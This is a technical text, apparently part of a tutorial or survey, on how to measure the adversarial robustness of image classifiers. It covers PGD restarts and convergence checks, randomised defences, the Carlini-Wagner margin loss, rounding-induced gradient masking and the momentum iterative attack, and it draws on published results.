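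The number of steps needed also varies by network. Between 250 and 1,000 steps, the weaker ResNet loses another three points, while the strongest S3TA-16 loses about half a point. Zoran and colleagues report that going beyond 1,000 steps made little difference for most models. They used up to 10,000 steps to generate example adversarial images.

Random restarts do not always change how two models compare. In *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, Takahashi, Yamabe and colleagues (2025) found that networks that subtract one attention map from another to suppress irrelevant parts of the input were easier to attack than standard ones at small ε. To check this, they reran PGD with three random starts per image. The attacks succeeded more often on every dataset, but the comparison between the two designs stayed the same.

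Their original results had averaged the success rate over several runs, which doesn't have the effect of a restart. If a single run succeeds on an image with probability p = 0.5, the average over three runs is still 0.5 in expectation, while the chance that at least one succeeds is 87.5%. Three starts are also too few to reveal much about hard images, because at p = 0.02 they raise the chance of success from 2% to only about 6%. The check makes it less likely that unlucky starts explain the difference between the designs, but it doesn't show how many adversarial examples both sets of attacks missed.

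### Checking for convergence

An attack has converged when a larger budget no longer lowers the robust accuracy. To check this, the evaluator can fix the number of restarts and plot accuracy against the number of iterations, for example at 10, 20, 50, 100, 200 and 500. She can then fix the iterations at a value where this curve is flat and plot accuracy against the number of restarts. Finally, she increases whichever budget is still lowering the accuracy.

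An evaluator needs to plot accuracy against both the number of restarts and the number of iterations, because accuracy can level off with more of one but still fall with more of the other. This happened with Hendrycks and colleagues' network and Yang and colleagues' baseline.

An evaluator who records which run first broke each image can plot the restart curve without running more attacks, because the record gives the accuracy after every smaller number of runs. A logarithmic axis for the number of runs suits this plot, since the curve for the made-up test set would still be visibly falling at 1,000 runs, whereas it would look nearly flat by then on a linear axis.

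The iteration curve needs more care because the best step size depends on the number of iterations. With a fixed step, a longer run may keep circling a maximum of the loss. Rescaling the step for each run length, as in Mądry and colleagues' 100-step rule, makes each point on the curve a separate attack. Yang and colleagues tried steps of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 with 10, 20 and 50 restarts. The smallest step always gave the lowest accuracy or tied for it, although on their baseline the accuracies for the three step sizes differed by only 0.2 percentage points at 50 restarts.

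A flat curve can still overstate robust accuracy, for example because the remaining adversarial examples may be rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 test images each have a success probability of p = 0.001 per restart. Ten further restarts give 1,000 chances of success on these images, and all of them fail with probability 0.999^1,000, or 37%. The evaluator would then see no change over ten restarts and might stop, although the score is one percentage point too high.

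More often, every run may share the same weakness, because all restarts use the same loss and gradients. If gradient masking makes those gradients useless, each run fails for the same reason, and both curves are flat. The formula assumes that p is above zero, and if p is zero for this attack, more runs won't help.

Zoran and colleagues report a flat curve that is far too high for a different reason. When each attack aims at one random class, accuracy for the strongest S3TA-16 levels off at about 46%. At the same ε, they measured an accuracy of 9.8% under a 200-step attack that accepted any wrong class. They had a reason to prefer random targets, since confusing two similar breeds of dog may not be a meaningful failure. But convergence means only that this attack has done about as well as it can, and the flat curve overestimates robust accuracy by at least 36 points.

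### Choosing better starting points and targets

A hard image may need hundreds of ordinary restarts, so raising p may be a better use of the budget than adding more of them. Two methods raise p by making the runs differ in ways that affect the classifier's output.

Random points in the ball are far apart in pixel space but change the logits very little, as the earlier calculation with 3,072 values illustrates. All the runs begin with nearly the same outputs, so many may move towards the same wrong class. Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020) proposed output-diversified starts in *Diversity Can Be Transferred* to address this.

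Their method first draws a random weight wₖ between −1 and 1 for every class k. It then takes a few gradient steps that increase the weighted sum of the logits,

w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_K z_K

and projects the image back into the allowed set after each step. Ordinary PGD starts from the resulting point. A new set of weights for the next restart pushes the logits in another direction. The extra cost is small, since a few additional steps are a minor part of a run of 20 or 100.

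The second method, MultiTargeted, assigns a different wrong class t to each restart. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) introduced it. Each run maximises z_t − z_y, the logit of class t minus the logit of the correct class y. If the difference becomes positive in any run, the model misclassifies the input.

The advantage of targeted attacks is clearest when the class with the second-highest logit is not the easiest one to reach. Suppose the correct class is "horse", and its logit leads "deer" by 1 and "dog" by 3 on the original image. Within ε, an attacker can reduce the lead over "deer" to 0.2 at best, but can make the "dog" logit exceed the "horse" logit by 0.4. An attack that always targets the strongest rival class will target "deer" from nearly every random start and fail, whereas a single run targeting "dog" can succeed.

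Running a targeted attack once for each wrong class takes nine runs with ten classes, but 999 with ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Evaluators therefore often target only the wrong classes with the highest logits, and AutoAttack targets at most nine. This restriction can make an attack fail where it would otherwise succeed, because the class that would have worked may have a lower logit.

### Repeated trials on randomised models

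A deterministic model always gives the same answer for the same image, so a success in any run proves that an adversarial example exists. But some defences add randomness when they classify, and an image can then produce an error simply because the evaluator tried it many times.

Let q be the probability that a randomised model mislabels a given unaltered image on one try. The probability of at least one error in R tries is 1 − (1 − q)^R. This is the same formula as for restarts, but here the repetitions measure the model's own inconsistency. With q = 0.05, the probability is 5% for one try, 40% for ten and 92% for 50. If an evaluator counts an image as broken after any error, most such images would count as broken after 50 tries without any attack.

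Checking for errors after every iteration makes this worse. Ten restarts of 100 steps require 1,000 checks, so even at q = 0.001, the probability of at least one error is 63%.

ME-Net, a defence by Yang and colleagues, is randomised in this way. It deletes random pixels from the image, reconstructs them from the rest, and classifies the reconstructed image. Its results with 100-step runs and a step size of 2/255 can be compared with the baseline's.

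| | 1 run | 10 runs | 20 runs | 50 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 45.1% | 43.4% | 42.7% | 41.7% |
| ME-Net | 53.5% | 48.7% | 47.2% | 44.8% |
| ME-Net's lead | 8.4 points | 5.3 points | 4.5 points | 3.1 points |

If the same networks produced the single-run and restart results, using 50 runs lowered ME-Net's accuracy by 8.7 points and the baseline's by 3.4. The restarts may have found adversarial examples that a single run missed, or ME-Net may have been more likely to misclassify an example by chance because it drew random pixels 50 times. Yang and colleagues used the worst result for each example and didn't test the two explanations separately.

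Another of their experiments suggests that luck has some effect on the results. When ME-Net classified each attacked image ten times with different deleted pixels and took a majority vote, its accuracy under a 100-step attack rose from 53.5% to 56.2%. The vote could only make a difference if some images got different labels on different tries.

As a simple control, the evaluator can repeat the evaluation with the same number of tries on unaltered images, and again on images with random noise of size ε. The errors on these images are a baseline for what repetition alone produces. The evaluator can also separate the search from the scoring by using any number of restarts to find the most damaging perturbation for each image, then classifying that one altered image many times with fresh randomness and reporting the average error. This is close to Goodfellow's advice to choose the perturbation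 that does best on average.

The effect of repeated trials also depends on how the model combines its random outputs. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, 2023) adds random noise to an internal layer, draws 100 samples for each image and takes a majority vote. Only the last few layers run 100 times, so the extra computation is about 2%. If single samples are wrong 5% of the time, independently of one another, the majority will practically never be wrong, even over repeated trials. The protection is weaker close to a decision boundary. If single samples are wrong 48% of the time, more than half of the 100 votes are wrong in about 31% of trials, and ten trials would almost certainly produce at least one error.

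The gradient the attacker follows during the search also depends on the random draw. During training, Addepalli and colleagues keep the noise fixed throughout each attack so that the loss function stays the same from one step to the next. An attacker who wants a perturbation that works for most draws has to average the gradient over many of them.

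## The Carlini-Wagner margin loss and why it is run with PGD

More restarts and steps can't help an attack whose loss has no usable gradient, because every run follows the same loss. Evaluators therefore also run PGD with the margin loss, which comes from an attack that Carlini and Wagner published in 2016. The original attack works differently from PGD and is used to measure something different, but papers use the name "CW" for both that attack and PGD with the margin loss.

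### The original L2 attack

PGD looks for any error within a fixed distance ε of the image. Carlini and Wagner's attack looks for the smallest perturbation that makes the network return a chosen wrong class t:

minimise ‖δ‖₂ over all δ for which x + δ has the label t and valid pixel values

Gradient methods can't handle the condition on the label directly, because the label jumps from one class to another. Carlini and Wagner replace the condition with a function f that is zero or negative exactly when the target has the highest logit, and add it to the quantity they minimise:

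‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

The constant c sets the balance between a small perturbation and a wrong label. The function f compares logits:

f(x′) = max( max_{i≠t} zᵢ − z_t , −κ )

The difference inside f is the highest logit among the other classes minus the target's logit. It is positive while the attack is failing and negative once the target has the highest logit. The confidence parameter κ sets how large the target's lead must be before f stops falling. This happens as soon as the target ties with the strongest other class when κ = 0, the value Carlini and Wagner used for their main results, and when its logit leads by 20 if κ = 20.

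To keep pixel values between 0 and 1, the attack writes each one as x′ᵢ = ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1) and optimises w, which can be any real number. Because tanh stays between −1 and 1, no w can push a pixel out of range. A w of 0 gives a pixel value of 0.5, a w of 2 gives 0.98 and a w of 5 gives 0.99995. The attack optimises w with Adam, which adapts the step size for each variable. Plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum found equally good solutions but took longer.

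The best c differs between images. If c is too small, the attack minimizes the loss by leaving the image almost unchanged, and the model still predicts the correct label. If c is too large, the distance term has almost no effect on the first steps, and the perturbation ends up larger than necessary. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, while with c above 1 it always succeeded but produced larger perturbations. Carlini and Wagner therefore use binary search to find the smallest c that still produces the target class.

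This means the attack takes a lot of computation. When Carlini and Wagner compared losses, they tried 20 values of c per image and target class, with 10,000 Adam steps for each value. That is 200,000 gradient computations, compared with 2,000 for PGD with 100 steps and 20 runs. Fewer Adam steps would usually have been nearly as good, since Adam came within 5% of the optimum in 1,000 steps 92% of the time.

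The resulting perturbations are so small that rounding pixel values to whole numbers from 0 to 255 can undo them. Carlini and Wagner therefore count an attack as successful only if it still works after rounding. When rounding weakens the attack, they search for a better rounded image by changing one pixel value at a time.

### Seven candidate losses

In a talk on the paper, Carlini and Wagner named the importance of the loss function as one of their two key insights. They tested seven candidates for f on 1,000 random cases. Candidates f₁ to f₅ use the softmax probabilities, while f₆ and f₇ use the logits. The table below gives the MNIST results with the tanh formula, for a random target class and for the hardest one. Distances are L2 lengths averaged over successful attacks only.

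| Loss | What it measures | Success, random target | Distance | Success, hardest target | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | cross-entropy for the target class | 100% | 4.35 | 100% | 7.76 |
| f₂ | highest other probability minus the target's | 44% | 3.22 | 18% | 2.93 |
| f₃ | a smoothed version of f₂ | 44% | 3.47 | 17% | 3.09 |
| f₄ | 0.5 minus the target's probability | 55% | 4.03 | 24% | 3.55 |
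| f₅ | a logarithm of the target's probability | 100% | 3.58 | 100% | 6.42 |
| f₆ | highest other logit minus the target's | 100% | 3.47 | 100% | 6.03 |
| f₇ | a smoothed version of f₆ | 100% | 3.53 | 100% | 6.20 |

The logit difference f₆ found the smallest perturbations among the losses that always succeeded and became the basis of the final attack. The short distances for f₂ and f₃ are misleading because they cover only the easier cases.

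Carlini and Wagner call cross-entropy the worst of the seven losses and report a threefold difference in quality between best and worst, but their table doesn't support this. Cross-entropy always succeeded, with perturbations about 25% longer than those of f₆ for random targets, while f₂, f₃ and f₄ failed on roughly half of the cases. (The printed formula for f₅ takes the logarithm of a number that is never positive, so it is probably a misprint.) The results strongly favor logit differences over probability differences, but they are weaker evidence against cross-entropy than the paper suggests.

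Carlini and Wagner explain the failures by observing that the target's logit changes almost linearly along the line from the original image to the adversarial example. The target's probability therefore follows an S-shaped curve, which is nearly flat at the start. The attack needs a very large c to move at all, and for f₄ it averaged about 1,000,000. Once the image has moved a little, the gradient grows exponentially and the same c makes the distance term negligible, so no single c works throughout the search.

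### Breaking defensive distillation

Defensive distillation, which had reduced the success of earlier attacks to almost zero, divides the logits by a temperature T, for example 100, before the softmax. The defender trains a network at this temperature and labels the training images with its output probabilities. The defender then trains a second network with the same architecture on these labels, also at temperature T, but runs it at temperature 1 after training.

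During training, the second network learns to produce logits about T times larger to compensate for the division by T. Carlini and Wagner found that the sum of the absolute logits averaged 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at T = 100. When the division is removed, the softmax receives these larger logits and gives one class a probability of almost exactly 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, the other probabilities and their gradients usually round to zero, so attacks that work from the probabilities have no gradient to follow.

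The logits still respond to changes in the image, and the logit-based attack succeeded on every image. For random target classes, distillation raised the average L2 distance from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds almost no value. That is fair for MNIST but understates the effect on CIFAR-10, where the distance nearly doubled. Even so, their L∞ attack on the distilled CIFAR-10 network needed an average change of only 0.023, or about 6/255, which is within the usual budget of 8/255.

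The effect of temperature supports the same conclusion. In the original evaluation of the defence, attack success fell from 91% at T = 1 to 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100. Under Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack, temperature had almost no correlation (−0.05) with the average distance to the adversarial examples. Raising the temperature had made the older attacks fail more often without moving the adversarial examples further away. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) describe distillation as the state of the art in its day in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, and note that Carlini and Wagner's attack defeated it within a year.

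Using logits alone is not enough. JSMA, an older attack that changes a few pixels at a time, can also work from logits, but it failed on distilled networks too. JSMA adds up the changes in all the other logits, including those of classes the network has no chance of predicting. If changing a pixel raises the target's logit by 10 and that of the least likely class by 15, JSMA doesn't change the pixel. The margin loss avoids this by comparing the target's logit only with the largest of the others.

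Carlini and Wagner also broke the defence by generating adversarial examples with a high κ on an ordinary network and testing them on the distilled one. Nearly all examples transferred between two ordinary networks at κ = 20, but transfer to the distilled network reached 100% only at κ = 40.

### The two gradients side by side

For evaluation with PGD, the attacker usually accepts any wrong class, so the margin loss compares the correct class y with its strongest rival r:

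margin = z_r − z_y

It is negative while the model is right and positive once the model is wrong. The attacker maximises it, and its gradient is

∇margin = ∇z_r − ∇z_y

The rival has a weight of +1, the correct class has −1, and all other classes have 0.

The cross-entropy loss is −z_y + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The gradient of the logarithm is the sum of all the logit gradients, each weighted by its class's probability, so

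∇CE = −(1 − p_y)∇z_y + Σ_{i≠y} pᵢ∇zᵢ

The probabilities of the wrong classes add up to 1 − p_y. The terms can therefore be regrouped as

∇CE = Σ_{i≠y} pᵢ(∇zᵢ − ∇z_y)

Each bracket is the gradient of the margin between one wrong class and the correct class, so the cross-entropy gradient is a sum of margin gradients weighted by the probabilities of the wrong classes. For logits of 2, 1 and 0 with the first class correct, cross-entropy weights the three logit gradients by −0.33, +0.24 and +0.09, while the margin loss weights them by −1, +1 and 0.

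The weights in the cross-entropy gradient sum to 1 − p_y, so the gradient shrinks as the model grows more confident in the correct class. The margin loss gradient has no such factor. With two classes, the two gradients point in the same direction, so both losses give the same signed step unless rounding error changes it. With more classes, the cross-entropy gradient also includes terms for incorrect classes other than the one with the highest logit.

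*How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks* (Däubener and Fischer, 2022) describes a geometric advantage of the margin loss. If the logits are linear in the input, the gradient of this loss is perpendicular to the boundary between the two classes, so it points along the shortest route to that boundary. The margin loss also simplifies attacks on randomised models, where the attacker must average over random draws. For a fixed rival class, averaging the logits and then taking the gradient gives the same result as averaging the gradients, which is generally not true of cross-entropy.

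How the gradient fades depends on which class the loss refers to. A targeted attack that minimises −log p_t has a gradient weight of 1 − p_t on the target, which is close to 1 while the attack is failing. In exact arithmetic, this gradient fades only after the attack has succeeded. On a computer, the gradient can still fail if the software rounds p_t to zero before taking the logarithm. Carlini and Wagner's account of flat probabilities therefore fits f₄ better than f₁, although they apply it to both.

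### Rounding in 32-bit arithmetic

Under an L∞ limit, PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so its steps are the same size however small the gradient is. But if the computer rounds a gradient to zero, it has no sign and the pixel value doesn't change.

Neural networks usually run in 32-bit arithmetic. Just above 1, neighbouring numbers are about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ apart, so adding a much smaller number to 1 has no effect. The smallest positive number it can represent is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵. The table shows the weights in the cross-entropy gradient when the correct class leads one rival by 2, 20 or 110 logits and all other classes are negligible.

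| Lead of the correct class | Exact size of both weights | Computed weight, correct class | Computed weight, rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.12 | −0.12 | 0.12 |
| 20 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 0 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 110 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁸ | 0 | 0 |

At a lead of 2, cross-entropy works normally. At a lead of 110, both of its weights are zero, so PGD never leaves its starting point. The margin loss has weights of −1 and +1 in all three cases.

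At a lead of 20, the computed gradient is nonzero but points in the wrong direction. The probability of the correct class rounds to exactly 1, so its weight, p_y − 1, becomes zero. The rival's weight stays nonzero because 32-bit numbers can represent 2.1 × 10⁻⁹. The computed gradient is therefore proportional to ∇z_r, while the exact gradient is proportional to ∇z_r − ∇z_y. As a result, the attack raises the rival's logit without accounting for changes in the correct one.

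Three pixel values, constructed to make the effect as clear as possible, show how much this can matter.

| | First value | Second value | Third value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∇z_y | +3 | −1 | −2 |
| ∇z_r | +1 | +2 | −1 |
| ∇z_r − ∇z_y | −2 | +3 | +1 |
| Exact signed step | − | + | + |
| Signed step after rounding | + | + | − |

The exact step reduces the lead of the correct class by 6α. The rounded step raises both logits by 4α and leaves the lead unchanged. In a real network the signs will agree on many pixels, so rounding is likely to weaken the attack but not make it fail completely.

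The gradient's direction becomes distorted at a lead of about 17 logits, and the gradient vanishes at about 104. Some hardware treats the smallest numbers as zero, which lowers the second threshold to about 88. In 64-bit arithmetic, the thresholds are about 37 and 745, so rerunning the attack in 64 bits is a simple check for rounding problems.

An evaluator who looks only for zero gradients would miss the range between the two thresholds. In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu (2025) identifies rounding and underflow (the loss of numbers too small to represent) in gradient computations as key causes of overestimated robustness. Yu proposes rescaling the logits by a factor chosen to minimise the error. In tests on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the resulting loss produced a stronger attack than either cross-entropy or the margin loss.

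### Dividing the logits by a constant

Dividing all logits by the same positive number changes the probabilities but not their order. Each image therefore keeps its label, and the network's adversarial examples stay the same. If measured robustness changes after such a division, the change must come from a flaw in the attack.

Croce and Hein ran this test on a CIFAR-10 network that Atzmon, Haim and colleagues published in 2019. They attacked 1,000 test images with 100 steps of PGD on the cross-entropy loss at ε = 0.031, first with the original logits and then with the logits divided by 10, 100 and 1,000. With the original logits, the gradient was zero for almost every pixel value, and PGD was ineffective. Rescaling alone gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness. For a lead of 110 logits, dividing by 10 leaves a lead of 11 and raises the weights from 10⁻⁴⁸ to about 0.00002, which is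 well within the range of 32-bit arithmetic.

Carlini and Wagner had found the same remedy for distillation. When they divided the logits by T inside the loss, the optimiser used in earlier attacks worked again, but the fast gradient sign method still failed, and they could not explain why.

The divisor has to be large enough to avoid rounding errors but small enough to keep the gradient concentrated on the highest-scoring wrong class. As the divisor grows, the softmax probabilities become more equal, and the cross-entropy gradient approaches a plain average over all the wrong classes. With a very small divisor, the highest-scoring wrong class dominates, and in exact arithmetic the gradient's direction approaches that of the margin loss.

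The margin loss avoids this choice. Croce and Hein ran PGD with both losses on the whole CIFAR-10 test set, using 100 steps and five restarts. The table gives the accuracy for their version of PGD with momentum and a step size of ε/4. Two of the networks come from Pang, Xu and colleagues (2020), who trained one with adversarial training and the other without it.

| Network | Clean | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, margin loss |
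|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.81% | 45.77% |
| Pang and colleagues, adversarially trained | 80.89% | 56.01% | 44.36% |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 81.30% | 78.94% | 40.21% |
| Pang and colleagues, not adversarially trained | 93.52% | 85.72% | 0.53% |

For Atzmon and colleagues' network, accuracy under the cross-entropy attack was 78.94% with all three step sizes that Croce and Hein tried, with and without momentum. Zero gradients would produce this result, because the step size can't matter if the attack never takes a step. Changing the loss lowered accuracy by almost 39 points, to about the same level as under the full AutoAttack (40.22%).

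Cross-entropy is sometimes the stronger loss. On the 25 CIFAR-10 networks that Croce and Hein tested at ε = 8/255, this version of PGD gave a lower accuracy with the margin loss on 16 and with cross-entropy on nine. The largest advantage for cross-entropy was 1.3 percentage points, while the largest for the margin loss was 85. An evaluator who can run only one of the two therefore risks much less with the margin loss, though running both is safer.

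### The margin loss inside the PGD loop

The attack that evaluators call "CW-PGD", or often just "CW", replaces the cross-entropy in PGD with the margin loss:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ(max_{i≠y} zᵢ − z_y)))

Running the margin loss with PGD keeps PGD's usual random start, step size and projection Π, and removes the original Carlini-Wagner attack's tanh formula, Adam optimizer, distance term and search over c.

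The loss is run with PGD mainly because robust accuracy is defined at a fixed ε. PGD can perturb every image by up to ε, and its projection keeps each intermediate image within that limit. The original attack doesn't limit distance, so the evaluator has to compare the size of each perturbation with ε afterwards to get a robust accuracy. If the attack finds an adversarial example slightly beyond ε, the image counts as robust, even if a longer search would have found one within ε.

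Removing the search over c also reduces computation. A 100-step run needs 100 gradient computations instead of up to 200,000, and the evaluator can use some of the saved computation for restarts.

Using the same PGD loop for both losses also isolates the effect of the loss. If CW-PGD breaks many more images than ordinary PGD with the same number of steps, step size and starting points, the difference must come from the loss. Comparing ordinary PGD with the original Carlini-Wagner attack would mix the effects of the loss, the optimiser, the treatment of pixel limits and the amount of computation.

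For L∞ evaluations, another reason to keep Carlini and Wagner's loss but run it with PGD is that their own L∞ attack improved little on repeated signed steps. The L∞ norm depends only on the largest change, so its gradient affects only one pixel value at a time. When they minimised it directly, the search swung back and forth between pixels with nearly equal changes. Their attack instead penalises every change above a threshold τ and lowers τ by 10% whenever all changes fit beneath it. This worked, but on their CIFAR-10 network the results were close to those of the basic iterative method, which takes repeated signed steps and was run at different values of ε to find the smallest that worked. For random targets, the average L∞ distance was 0.013 with their attack and 0.014 with the iterative method. For the easiest target class, the iterative method was slightly better, at 0.0078 compared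 with 0.0092. Under L2, by contrast, their attack clearly beat the earlier ones.

Replacing the tanh formula with clipping makes little difference. Carlini and Wagner tested f₆ with both, and the average distance for random targets was 3.47 with tanh and 3.41 with clipping. They call the clipping version "projected gradient descent", but it differs from the PGD attack that evaluators use today because it clips only to the valid pixel range and does not project onto an ε-ball.

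Unlike the original attack, the hybrid doesn't find the smallest perturbation for each image. Suppose the original attack finds L2 distances of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 for four images. These distances give the accuracy at every ε, such as 75% at 0.3, 50% at 0.5 and 25% at 0.7. A PGD run at ε = 0.5 gives only the 50%, and the evaluator needs another run for each further ε. The run also doesn't show that the third image needs a smaller perturbation than the fourth. Evaluators who need this information still use minimum-norm attacks, usually ones faster than the original.

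Mądry and colleagues included PGD with the margin loss among their test attacks, labelling it "CW", or "CW+" when κ = 50. On their MNIST network, accuracy after 40 steps was 93.2% with cross-entropy, 94.0% with CW and 93.9% with CW+. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 45.8% after 20 steps with cross-entropy and 46.8% after 30 steps with CW. The margin loss therefore gave a slightly weaker attack on both networks, even with 10 more steps on CIFAR-10.

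These results agree with Croce and Hein's later figures for Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, and they fit the rounding analysis. Adversarial training lowers the network's confidence on many attacked images, so the correct class leads by far less than 17 logits and cross-entropy loses nothing to rounding. A slightly weaker CW result on such a network doesn't justify leaving the attack out when testing other networks. Mądry and colleagues list the attacks separately and don't report how many images only the margin loss broke, so we can't tell from their results what it would have added to a combined score.

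### Where the margin loss falls short

The margin loss still depends on the scale of the logits, so multiplying them by 10 multiplies the loss by 10. This doesn't affect signed steps in exact arithmetic, but Croce and Hein point out that an extreme rescaling could in principle cause gradient masking, for example by making the logits so small that their gradients round to zero. Their alternative, the DLR loss, removes the dependence on scale by dividing the margin by another logit difference.

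Scale matters more in practice for κ, which is measured in logits. The absolute logits of Carlini and Wagner's ordinary network summed to 5.8 on average, so an attack on it may never reach a κ of 50. The distilled network's logits were about 83 times larger, so a lead of 50 there corresponds to a lead of only 0.6 on the ordinary network. Two evaluations with the same κ can therefore stop at very different levels of confidence.

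The loss also uses only the rival class with the highest logit at each step, and another class's boundary can be closer, as in the earlier example of the horse, the deer and the dog. For logits that are linear in the input, the L2 distance to a boundary is the logit gap divided by the length of the margin gradient. A rival 1 logit behind with a gradient of length 0.5 has its boundary at a distance of 2, while a rival 1.5 logits behind with a gradient of length 3 has its boundary at a distance of only 0.5. The margin loss uses the first rival, and each step toward that rival tends to keep its logit the highest among the wrong classes. Cross-entropy also gives the second rival some weight, and a targeted run on every wrong class avoids the problem. Carlini and Wagner took the targeted approach and describe untargeted attacks as more efficient but often less accurate.

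*Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) points out that when one of the loss's two terms, z_r and −z_y, has a much larger gradient than the other, it determines the sign of the combined gradient at nearly every pixel. The other term then has almost no effect on the attack. This resembles the rounding error at a lead of 20 logits, but it comes from the network itself, so 64-bit arithmetic won't remove it.

The proposed remedy, Margin Decomposition, starts each run by attacking only one of the two terms, alternating between them across restarts. After a set number of steps, the run switches to the full margin loss. The first stage moves the image to a point where the terms may be better balanced, and the second tries to make the network misclassify it. A large gap between a network's accuracy under PGD and under Margin Decomposition indicates that it has this problem. The extra attack adds little for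 the many networks that don't.

The last weakness arises only when the evaluator limits the loss with κ. In PGD, the limited version is

min( max_{i≠y} zᵢ − z_y , κ )

Once the wrong class leads by more than κ, the loss is constant and its gradient is zero. With κ = 0, the attack therefore stops just past the decision boundary. This is enough to count an error on a deterministic model, provided the evaluator checks the final image as it would be stored. But an image this close to the boundary can return to the correct class when its pixels are rounded to integer values for storage, or when a randomised model draws new noise.

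Such an image is also less likely to fool a different network. Mądry and colleagues tested this by attacking a separately trained copy of their CIFAR-10 network and running the original on the resulting images. The original's accuracy was 64.2% on images from seven steps of PGD with cross-entropy and 78.7% on images from 30 steps of CW. On MNIST, raising κ to 50 lowered accuracy in the same kind of test from 97.0% to 96.4%. An evaluator who only needs to count errors at a fixed ε on a deterministic model can leave out the limit. If the images have to fool anything other than that model, the evaluator should raise κ or remove the limit.

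### Telling the two "CW" attacks apart

A paper that reports a result for "CW" may have run either attack. The settings usually show which one it was.

| | Original attack | Margin loss in PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | average perturbation size, often with a success rate near 100% | accuracy at a fixed ε |
| Settings | c, number of binary-search steps, learning rate | ε, step size, number of steps, restarts |
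| Optimiser | Adam | signed or normalised gradient steps |
| How pixels stay valid | tanh formula | projection after each step |
| Most common norm | L2 | L∞ |

The parameter κ doesn't show which attack was run, because both the original Carlini-Wagner attack and PGD with the margin loss can use it. The norm alone doesn't show this either, since PGD with the margin loss also works under an L2 limit and Carlini and Wagner published attacks for three norms. If the text gives no settings, the code will contain a tanh and a constant c for the original attack, or a projection onto the ε-ball for PGD.

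A 100% success rate for the original attack means only that it found an adversarial example for every image, however large the perturbation, so it doesn't imply a robust accuracy of 0% at ε = 8/255. High accuracy under the original attack can be just as misleading if the evaluator used a single fixed c. On Carlini and Wagner's undefended MNIST network, for example, the attack would have failed on most images with c fixed at 0.05.

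## Momentum in the iterative attack (MIM)

The momentum iterative method (MIM) changes how the attacker combines gradients from successive steps, whereas the margin loss changes her objective. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) introduced MIM as MI-FGSM in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*. They wanted to fool networks that the attacker can't inspect, which is a different task from white-box evaluation.

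### The algorithm

The attack starts from the clean image, x⁰ = x, with an accumulated gradient of g⁰ = 0. Each of its T iterations then makes two updates:

gᵗ⁺¹ = μ · gᵗ + ∇ₓL(xᵗ, y) / ‖∇ₓL(xᵗ, y)‖₁

xᵗ⁺¹ = xᵗ + (ε/T) · sign(gᵗ⁺¹)

Dong and colleagues divide each gradient by its L1 norm ‖·‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of all its entries, because the size of the gradient varies a lot between iterations. Without the division, one gradient 100 times larger than the rest could determine the direction in which most pixels change for the remainder of the run. They add that any other norm would also work.

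The decay factor μ sets how much past gradients influence each step. A gradient from k iterations ago has a weight of μᵏ, so μ = 1 gives all past gradients equal weight. With μ = 0, only the current gradient counts. Normalizing it doesn't change the signs of its entries, so the attack becomes the basic iterative method with a step of ε/T.

The original algorithm doesn't project onto the ε-ball, because T steps of ε/T can't move a pixel value by more than ε. Values still need clipping to the valid pixel range. But a value reaches the edge of the ball only if all its steps go the same way. With ten steps, a single step in the wrong direction leaves it at most 0.8ε from where it started. Like PGD, some later versions, such as the one in *On the Robustness of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2024), project after each step and let the evaluator choose the step size.

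### Four steps on two pixel values

Suppose ε is 8 and T is 4, so each step has size 2. The loss rises with the first pixel value at a constant slope of 1. Along the second value, the loss has a small hump, with a slope of 3 at the original value, −1 after a change of 2, and 1 from a change of 4 onwards. The table shows the steps of the plain sign attack and of MIM with μ = 1. Each pair gives the first value, then the second.

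| Step | Plain: gradient | Plain: total change | MIM: normalised gradient | MIM: accumulated gradient | MIM: total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 3) | (2, 2) | (0.25, 0.75) | (0.25, 0.75) | (2, 2) |
| 2 | (1, −1) | (4, 0) | (0.5, −0.5) | (0.75, 0.25) | (4, 4) |
| 3 | (1, 3) | (6, 2) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1.25, 0.75) | (6, 6) |
| 4 | (1, −1) | (8, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1.75, 1.25) | (8, 8) |

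The plain attack moves the second value back and forth between 0 and 2 and leaves it where it began. In MIM, the strong positive gradient from the first step outweighs the weaker negative one from the second, so the attack continues past the hump. If the slope changes evenly between the listed points, the plain attack raises the loss by 8 and MIM raises it by 14.

The result depends on μ and on the loss rising again beyond the hump. With μ below 2/3, the second step would have turned back, and with μ = 0.5 the attack oscillates just as the plain one does. If the slope had stayed at −1, MIM would have gone on to 4, returned through 2 and finished at 0, the same place as the plain attack.

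Momentum can keep an input value from reversing direction, but it can't shorten the step because the sign function discards the size of the accumulated gradient. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks with Better Optimizer*, point out that MIM, like the iterative attack without momentum, uses a constant step and therefore oscillates near a maximum late in the run.

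A long memory also makes the attack slow to reverse a pixel's direction. Suppose a pixel's normalised gradient has been positive for 30 steps and then becomes negative with the same size. With μ = 1, the pixel changes direction only after 31 negative gradients. *DRIFT* (2025), a paper on a defence, runs MIM with μ = 1 for 40 steps, so such a pixel would not reverse before the attack ended. With μ = 0.9, it would reverse after seven negative gradients.

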